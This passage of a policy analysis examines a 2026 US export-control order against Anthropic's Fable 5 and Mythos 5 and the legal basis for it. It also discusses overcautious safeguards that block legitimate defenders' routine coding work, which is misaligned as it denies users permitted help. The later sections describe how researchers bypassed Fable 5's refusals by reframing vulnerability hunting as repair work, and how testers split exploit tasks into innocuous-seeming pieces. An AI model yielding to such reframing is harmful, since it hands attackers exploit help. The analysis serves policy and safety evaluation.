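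The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. If true, this is strong evidence that the order had other causes, but it comes from unnamed sources in a single newspaper. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper, and that Amazon looks less responsible for the order if the government was already preparing to act. There is no sign that Bezos influenced the reporting, and the White House confirmed the earlier threat to Axios. However, Gizmodo goes too far in suggesting that the directive was "locked and loaded". The administration was reviewing the idea and one agency was arguing for it, but that doesn't mean anyone had decided to issue the directive.

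Another story about the NSA deserves less weight. it-daily's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Allegedly Breaches NSA Systems* repeats a claim that Mythos broke into the agency's classified systems during an authorized test on June 11, and that this was a key trigger for the controls. Sacks did not mention such a test when he explained the decision. A successful break-in would have alarmed officials about Mythos's capabilities, but it would not have shown whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

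The day after the order, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He had one unnamed source, and it was unclear which group this was or how the White House had learned of it. Nolan's summary of the report says instead that the group used the bypass Amazon discovered, which would have been far more serious because an adversary would already have been exploiting the flaw. Albergotti's article, as updated that Saturday evening, mentions only access to Mythos.

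The suspected China-linked group may have been SK Telecom, the Korean telecom company. Gizmodo reads the later Post story this way. It would explain why an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the controls, since Anthropic had already dealt with SK Telecom separately by then. If the group was SK Telecom, the two are one piece of evidence about the government's motives, and counting them separately would exaggerate the case against Anthropic.

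The form of the order also suggests that worries about Mythos mattered. The order covered Mythos 5 as well, although the public had no access to that model and the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. It also restricted use by foreign nationals, although an American criminal could use a bypass just as well as a foreign one. Both features fit a concern about foreign access better than a concern about the bypass. They aren't conclusive, because the two products share an underlying model and export controls restrict foreigners by design. Officials who used export controls in a hurry might have written much the same order for either reason.

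The government took no similar action against other developers, even though Jassy had reportedly warned Bessent about all of them. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. That distinction is reasonable if the bypass gave people Mythos-level help, which Anthropic denies.

The dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest influence to assess. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department wanted a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never applied to an American company. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

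Sacks wrote that people who tied the export controls to this dispute were wrong, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. On the same Saturday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to end its contract with Anthropic. Hegseth's post connected the two, but it doesn't show that he had any part in the decision to impose the export controls. Relations had improved somewhat in April, when Anthropic coordinated the release of Mythos with security agencies. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish about national security.

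Officials probably believed Jassy over Amodei, who told them the bypass was minor, because the Pentagon dispute and the argument over Glasswing had left them with little trust in Anthropic. One administration official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance and were now having doubts: "They screwed us." There is no direct evidence that officials used the bypass to retaliate for earlier disputes.

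Amazon's report was thus probably the immediate cause of the order, and it largely determined the timing. It was probably not sufficient by itself, since the same report about a company the administration trusted might have led to a few phone calls and a quiet repair. It is harder to say whether the government would have imposed controls without the report. The NSA was reportedly asking for them, and at least five other companies were calling too, but as late as Tuesday the government had let Anthropic release the model.

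## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Lutnick addressed it to Dario Amodei and didn't make it public. Its wording is known only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later.

### What the letter required

Anthropic now needed a licence from the Commerce Department to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries,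 and releasing it to a foreign person inside the country. The order would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, revised or withdrew it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organization that isn't incorporated in the United States. Anthropic told its customers that the order covered "any foreign national", which is slightly too broad because that phrase includes lawful permanent residents.

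In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing an "unacceptable risk" that the models would end up serving foreign military intelligence. He did not mention cybersecurity or Andy Jassy's warning about the bypass. Anthropic could not have worked out from the letter what to fix.

### Why a limit on foreigners cut off everyone

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency (BIS, *§ 734.13 Export*, 2016). If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer, it needs whatever licence it would need to send the designs to China. It might not need one to show them to a Canadian engineer. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule doesn't apply to naturalized US citizens or US permanent residents.

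Lutnick's letter required a licence for every country, so the rules no longer distinguished between a Chinese engineer and a Canadian one. If using a model counts as receiving it, Anthropic needed a licence before a Canadian student in Chicago could ask Fable 5 a question.

Anthropic could presumably have blocked connections from abroad, but it would still have had to identify the foreigners among its users in the United States, and neither an internet address nor a credit card shows a person's citizenship. Mistakes carried criminal penalties, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make American customers notice the order, but the legal risk is enough to explain the company's decision.

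### The powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a BIS rule about military intelligence and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about emerging technology, but neither fits the order well.

Under the military-intelligence rule, BIS may write to a company and require a licence for specific exports that might reach military intelligence bodies in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. Commerce has often used letters of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the text leaked, accepts that the tool was not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

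The government's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion. A user in Belgium could pass Fable 5's answers to Chinese intelligence, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing. But that reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful product, which would make the list of countries pointless. BIS also reviews applications for exceptions to the rule with a presumption of denial.

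The emerging-technology section of the US Code lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what Lutnick did. However, this power covers only technology that several government departments have together identified as essential to national security, through a process that includes a period for public comment.

On June 18, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had gone through that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, because "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from licences (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of the letters, but it doesn't show that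 anyone had identified the technology. If nobody had, the emerging-technology section was probably unavailable and the order depended on the military-intelligence rule alone.

Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce unit that tests AI models. Yet agencies in the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days before the order, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Amazon's finding could have changed the department's mind, but the evaluation would then have been very quick.

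Other legal routes would have had problems too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items. The category for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

This is the central legal question because almost everyone the order affected was only sending prompts and reading answers. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either with a foreign person. Fable 5 users never see the model's weights or code. According to the Harvard essay, BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and explained in 2016 that potential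 access to technology alone is not a release.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other software use a model.) Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Lutnick had used powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems. The House also seems to have doubted that existing law clearly covers remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

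The government's case is better than these comments suggest. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, considers the order's legal framework "facially plausible". The case is easiest to make for the weights, because they are the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so this argument applies only to staff.

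For customers, the government could argue that the models' answers are the export. BIS's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build such software, the answer would be a written exchange of technology, which counts as a "release" without stretching the term. An answer about French grammar would not count, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block dangerous answers. Rozenshtein points out that this was the fact in dispute. The Harvard essay raises the difficulty that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention their answers.

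Commerce might also point to distillation, in which somebody trains a copy of a model on its answers, and argue that access to the model therefore amounts to slow access to its technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this with ordinary software. A skilled person can reconstruct human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. This is a good reply, but Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities through distillation, and the government could cite those complaints against it. In any case, distillation has little to do with Amazon's bypass.

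Some lawyers would put speed ahead of these distinctions. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the view that when officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. This is reasonable as emergency policy for a day or two, but the controls lasted 18 days, and an emergency doesn't give Commerce a legal power it otherwise lacks.

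Overall, Commerce probably had authority over the weights and possibly over some answers, but its claim over every use of the models was weak.

### Notice, review and free speech

The US Code exempts most export-control decisions from the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Commerce doesn't have to give a company in Anthropic's position a hearing, and a court can't apply the usual test of whether the agency acted arbitrarily. To challenge the order, the company would mainly have to argue that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

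Imposing a control is also easier than getting an exception to it. Lutnick could send his letter without any other department's agreement, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications. The Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but not to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that officials should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

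The constitutional argument comes from the 1990s, when the government tried to control exports of encryption software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) fought those controls and helped establish that "code is speech" under the First Amendment. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Bullock also raised the First Amendment.

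The encryption cases don't settle the matter, because they involved people who wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code secret and sells answers. A judge would have to decide whether those answers are protected speech, or whether Americans have a right to receive them, and weigh the national security claim.

A narrower argument in the statute might have let a judge avoid that decision. US sanctions law bars the government from restricting "informational materials" such as books. The Harvard essay describes this as a limit that export-control rules lack. But the emerging-technology section that Lutnick cited has an exception for technology described in the same part of sanctions law. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question, but if they do, Lutnick could not have used that section against them.

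### What courts and officials have settled

No court appears to have ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case once the models were available again, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

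A Just Security article on the June 2 executive order had predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits for AI models without a plausible statutory basis. But the government imposed a requirement on doubtful authority and withdrew it before a judge could rule. A company that can get its product back through a few weeks of negotiation has little reason to spend months in court, so the next order may escape review too.

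Commerce has not given up its legal theory. When Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any export "including deemed export or deemed reexport" of the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This implies that it had needed one before. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he also reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, without giving criteria for doing so.

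### Who lost access

Legion's case showed how an order aimed at foreigners could hurt an American company. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so they would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and told the court that Fable 5 was integral to building and running its platform. Both claims are hard to take at face value because the model had been on sale for only three days. Legion's claim that it would lose ground to competitors during a long suspension is more believable.

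Security professionals lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, partly for this reason.

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Rozenshtein warned that this could keep the company from using some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. On June 26, Lutnick exempted these employees for Mythos 5 only, in the same letter that let selected organizations and their foreign staff use that model again. It is unknown how much the restriction slowed the repair.

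The order applied to allied governments as well as hostile ones. UK AISI, one of the few government bodies equipped to assess the models independently, lost access while it was testing them. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption and Donald Trump refused, according to Gizmodo. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies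 were supposed to be using the model for defence at the time.

The practical damage over 18 days was probably modest, since Anthropic's older models still worked, but the damage to trust may last longer. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". European politicians had been making that argument for some time, and the Commission had proposed measures on technological independence earlier in June, but the shutdown gave them a much better example.

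### The complaint that OpenAI was left alone

The order didn't apply to OpenAI, although the Financial Times reported that the company's leading models had shown comparable abilities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the government using export controls "selectively on a disfavored firm". Whether the complaint is fair depends largely on what Amazon's bypass unlocked.

BIS can send these letters to individual companies, so singling out one company is not unlawful in itself. It would matter if Anthropic could show that the government was punishing it for the Pentagon dispute. Commerce did not explain what set Fable 5 apart, which made the suspicion of retaliation harder to dismiss.

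OpenAI was also affected. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, and the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). But a 12-day delay to a new product is much milder than the withdrawal of one that customers already use. The government also allowed GPT-5.5 to stay on the market, though Anthropic said that this OpenAI model could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

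### What else a government can do about a bypass

The government's mildest tool is a private request. This had worked a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic quickly cut off SK Telecom's access to Mythos after the government asked. Withdrawing a flagship product was much more to ask, and Anthropic wouldn't do it over a bypass it considered minor. Bracy reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

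It is hard to exhaust the alternatives within hours. A deadline of several days, with a description of the flaw, would at least have given Anthropic time to test Amazon's claim. But attackers might have used the bypass before the deadline, so the choice depended on how dangerous the bypass was and whether anyone else knew about it.

A limited release is easiest before launch, as with GPT-5.6, because nobody loses existing access. Lutnick's June 26 letter allowed a similar limited release of Mythos 5 after launch. He could have included the letter's exemptions on June 12, which would have kept the model available to trusted American defenders and Anthropic's own engineers. An order confined to the countries in the military-intelligence rule would also have been easier to defend legally, though Anthropic would still have had trouble identifying those countries' citizens in the United States.

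A public warning would have been the least disruptive measure. Just Security urged Commerce to describe the threat, explain what Anthropic had to do about it and say whether other models might have the same weakness. Officials could have done this without revealing the bypass method, and other developers could then have checked their own products. But a warning doesn't stop an attacker, and users can't patch a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, so a warning would not have been enough for officials who believed the danger was immediate.

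According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer didn't cooperate with the government before release, and that companies now knew this. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the June 12 order against Anthropic. It may have been willing to do so anyway, but since the order, any developer that gets a private request from the government has had to consider that a letter might follow.

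## How serious the Fable 5 bypass was, and how the models were restored

Amazon has not published its researchers' report. Most public information about the finding comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request.

### What Amazon's researchers obtained

According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris gives more detail in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source programs whose flaws were already in the public CVE catalogue, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a plain request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as repair work. They then turned its answers into test scripts through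 several manual steps.

There is no sign that Amazon used Fable 5 to discover unknown software flaws. Testing with known flaws is a sensible way to check whether a safeguard holds, but it gives little evidence of how much the model could help a skilled attacker.

Moussouris says the scripts tested patches, while Anthropic says the code demonstrated an exploit. They may be describing the same thing, because programmers often test a patch by running code that triggers the flaw in the old version and checking that it no longer does so in the new one. An attacker could start from the same code, but it may be far from a finished attack, and nobody can judge how far without seeing it.

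*'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) relays Moussouris's statement that Amazon researchers produced the findings. An Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) calls the document the White House's report. These are probably the same document, but officials may have had further evidence that Moussouris didn't see.

### Whether other models would have given the same help

After the order, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration: those three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

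This is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Anyone could have gotten them from an older or smaller model, or from a Chinese one that an American export order doesn't cover.

It is much weaker evidence about the bypass itself. Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 will often answer an easy question equally well, so the seriousness of the bypass depends on whether the technique would also have worked on a hard question that Fable 5 could answer and Haiku couldn't. Testing this would mean trying the technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic describes no such test. It does say that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That could mean the technique fails on hard tasks, or only that Amazon's tasks were easy.

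The comparison has smaller weaknesses too. Some of the flaws were already public, so a model might have reproduced them from its training data instead of finding them. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or whether the other models' safeguards were on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, although it reviewed the report and evidence with Amazon and the government.

Anthropic calls the bypass minor, meaning that it reached only tasks the company blocks out of caution. The vulnerability finding fits that description, because Anthropic's July post on Fable 5's safeguards classed such work as low-risk when other models can already find the same flaws. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because in the same post Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk and said it blocks "the automatic generation of exploits". Anthropic would presumably answer that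 it isn't worried about a demonstration that every tested model can write. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because they haven't seen the code.

### The officials' fear and Moussouris's objection

Administration officials were worried about more than the answers in Amazon's report. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) cites three people briefed on the talks, who said officials still believed on June 15 that users could disable some of Fable 5's guardrails to reach Mythos's stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the officials were right. But they haven't published a test that supports their view either, and they had the burden of proof once they had taken the product away from everybody.

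Moussouris went further than Anthropic and wrote that the finding was "Defense Oriented Prompting", "not a jailbreak". Defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm that it worked. In her view, the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" because removing that ability would make the model worse at defence.

Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to Willison. When she wrote, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. CyberScoop reported that she was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter against the controls. She acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so the letter is evidence of how much defenders valued Fable 5 but little evidence of how serious the bypass was.

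She is probably right that the work was defensive. It was still a bypass in the ordinary sense, because Fable 5 refused a request and the researchers then got much the same help by rephrasing it. Her complaint applies better to the first refusal, since it seems odd to let a model repair a flaw but forbid it to look for one that any competitor can find.

The best public evidence on the officials' fear came later and concerns Fable 5.1, the successor Anthropic released on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about 74 hours of attacks by a contractor, Trajectory Labs, whose testers sent more than 6,500 requests to try to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten attempts, they split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Six of these attempts produced no working exploit,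 and the other four succeeded only after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

The officials were therefore right that harmless-looking requests can add up to part of an attack. But in these tests, such requests got far less than the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done about as well unaided, though it doesn't report having tested this. If so, Fable 5.1's help would be of almost no use to an attacker.

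The June bypass looks minor on the public evidence, because nobody has shown that it produced anything an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Judging it confidently would require Amazon's prompts and outputs, the number of flaws and attempts, and whatever tests the government ran, none of which is public.

### The safety margin

Anthropic addressed the bypass with a new safety classifier. According to SC Media, Fable 5's existing system worked in two stages. A probe screened the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier then made the final decision on anything the probe flagged.

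The classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This makes small errors less dangerous, because a user who fools the classifier slightly will get help only with something in the margin. To get help with dangerous material, the user would have to fool it much more badly.

Because attackers are rare, a wide margin interrupts far more honest users than attackers. If, for illustration, one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifier wrongly interrupted 1% of the honest ones, it would interrupt about a hundred honest sessions for every malicious session.

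When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. The average also covers all users, and a security engineer would presumably have triggered the safeguards much more often than somebody drafting emails.

### What the new classifier blocks

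Anthropic trained the new classifier while working with the government. It says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When that happens, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers the request instead.

This arrangement is odd because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so people could still get those answers from Claude. The block makes sense only as a way to keep people from using the technique to reach capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. By fixing the bypass this way, Anthropic took some precaution against the possibility officials were worried about, even though it maintained that the report showed nothing of the kind.

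A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts is less effective against a user who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect someone who tried a hundred times.

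CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the words "extraordinarily strong" to CAISI, but they come from Anthropic's summary, and CAISI's own findings are not public. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because its own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick restricted the model on June 12.

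### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic didn't say how many additional harmless coding requests the new classifier would flag. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Moussouris saw this as the outcome she had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations would never qualify for the less restricted Mythos. She also thought every American developer was now under pressure to make its safeguards oversensitive, to avoid an export order of its own. Her prediction was half right. Anthropic did find a way to block the technique, but the fix hindered legitimate users, as she had said it would, though she didn't measure how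 much either.

Anthropic first loosened Fable 5's safeguards on August 7, when it reduced the number of times the model handed a biology question to a weaker model by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). This did not help programmers, because the cybersecurity classifier stayed the same.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than on Fable 5. It also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same claim. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Blocking those requests used to count as correct, but they are now allowed.

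Anthropic also tested the classifiers on a sample of real cybersecurity traffic that another model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5 had, but more than Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking and has a narrower safety margin. None of these figures isolates the false positives caused by the classifier Anthropic added in July. The system card compares Fable 5.1's false positives with Fable 5's "at launch", before the July classifier existed, and the announcement refers only to Fable 5's "previous" safeguards.

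Customers complained in the meantime. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

The looser rules don't seem to have made serious misuse easier. In Anthropic's test, an automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times per task, and Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. The company says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for either model. Fable 5.1 still redirects requests for exploits, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source code.

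The September rules also cast doubt on how dangerous the June finding was. Another outside tester, Gray Swan, got Fable 5.1 to find known flaws in code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic noted that its policy now permits both. Both results are close to what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so within three months of the export order Anthropic was openly offering much of the help that had prompted it. The tests published since suggest that Anthropic is more likely to have been too cautious in June than too relaxed in September.

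### From the failed talks to the return on July 1

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. David Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved". On Monday the Anthropic staff met government researchers from CAISI at the Commerce Department and repeated that the concerns were overblown. The talks ended without a deal and were at an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan.

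Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. This may have been one obstacle, because no developer knows how to build such guardrails. The talks had resumed by June 18, when Politico reported that the two sides were working on a joint way to judge which future bypasses were dangerous. That aim was more realistic because it allowed for some bypasses.

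A change of negotiator also seems to have helped. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Dario Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense because the government could check a list of organisations, but it couldn't check Fable 5's millions of users and had to rely on the classifiers for them.

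Lutnick said Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks and had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Wingrove and Metz found it unclear which steps had satisfied him. The new classifier can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic built it for Fable 5, and Mythos 5 returned first. Promises of future cooperation probably mattered too, as did control over who received the model.

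Axios reported the next day that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to release, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed. Neither has said publicly whether or why it changed its position. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30 and wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own products, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as quickly as possible.

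Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to the wider Project Glasswing group. In September, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was also available only to a set of American organisations.

### Anthropic's four commitments

When Anthropic announced the models' return, it made four commitments to the government. They combine work the company was already doing with new proposals, and they include no deadlines or amounts. Anthropic had strong reasons to be accommodating. Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off its models again could hinder its plan to go public.

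Under the first commitment, the government gets expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. Fable 5.1 was an obvious occasion for such a test. When Anthropic announced the model, it described outside testing of the cybersecurity safeguards by two organisations it had commissioned and by Gray Swan. It did not mention a government test, though one may have taken place privately.

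Anthropic's second commitment is to investigate quickly when it identifies a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, notify the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and by its own reading Amazon's finding might not have qualified. The company also promised to share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House had launched the clearinghouse by mid-July, according to Moussouris, but there is no public record of what Anthropic has contributed.

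Anthropic's third promise was to set up dedicated teams for research on shared government priorities and to provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. It hasn't said how many people or how much computing power this involves. The closest visible result is a programme, developed with the government, that gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September, but the programme is mainly meant to give professionals access rather than to support research on AI security.

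The fourth commitment was to work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry. It has produced more public work than the other commitments. In July, Anthropic released the draft severity scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft is still well short of a common standard. Anthropic said it wanted the eventual rules written into regulation that applied equally to every leading developer.

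## Similar findings that led to no withdrawal

Bypasses of leading AI models were common by June 2026. Six months earlier, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, had reported that his team could still bypass the safeguards of every leading model it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) wrote that this took about five hours of work for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Some models had improved greatly within six months, but a model's capability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attack. The Next Web reported that in 2026 Cisco researchers tried to get bioweapon information out of 15 models, including some of Amazon's own, and succeeded in between 8% and 88% of attempts.

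Several other findings from 2026 resemble Amazon's, and one concerned the same model in the same week, but none led to a withdrawal. The existence of a bypass therefore can't explain why the US government restricted Fable 5.

### UK AISI's bypass of Fable 5

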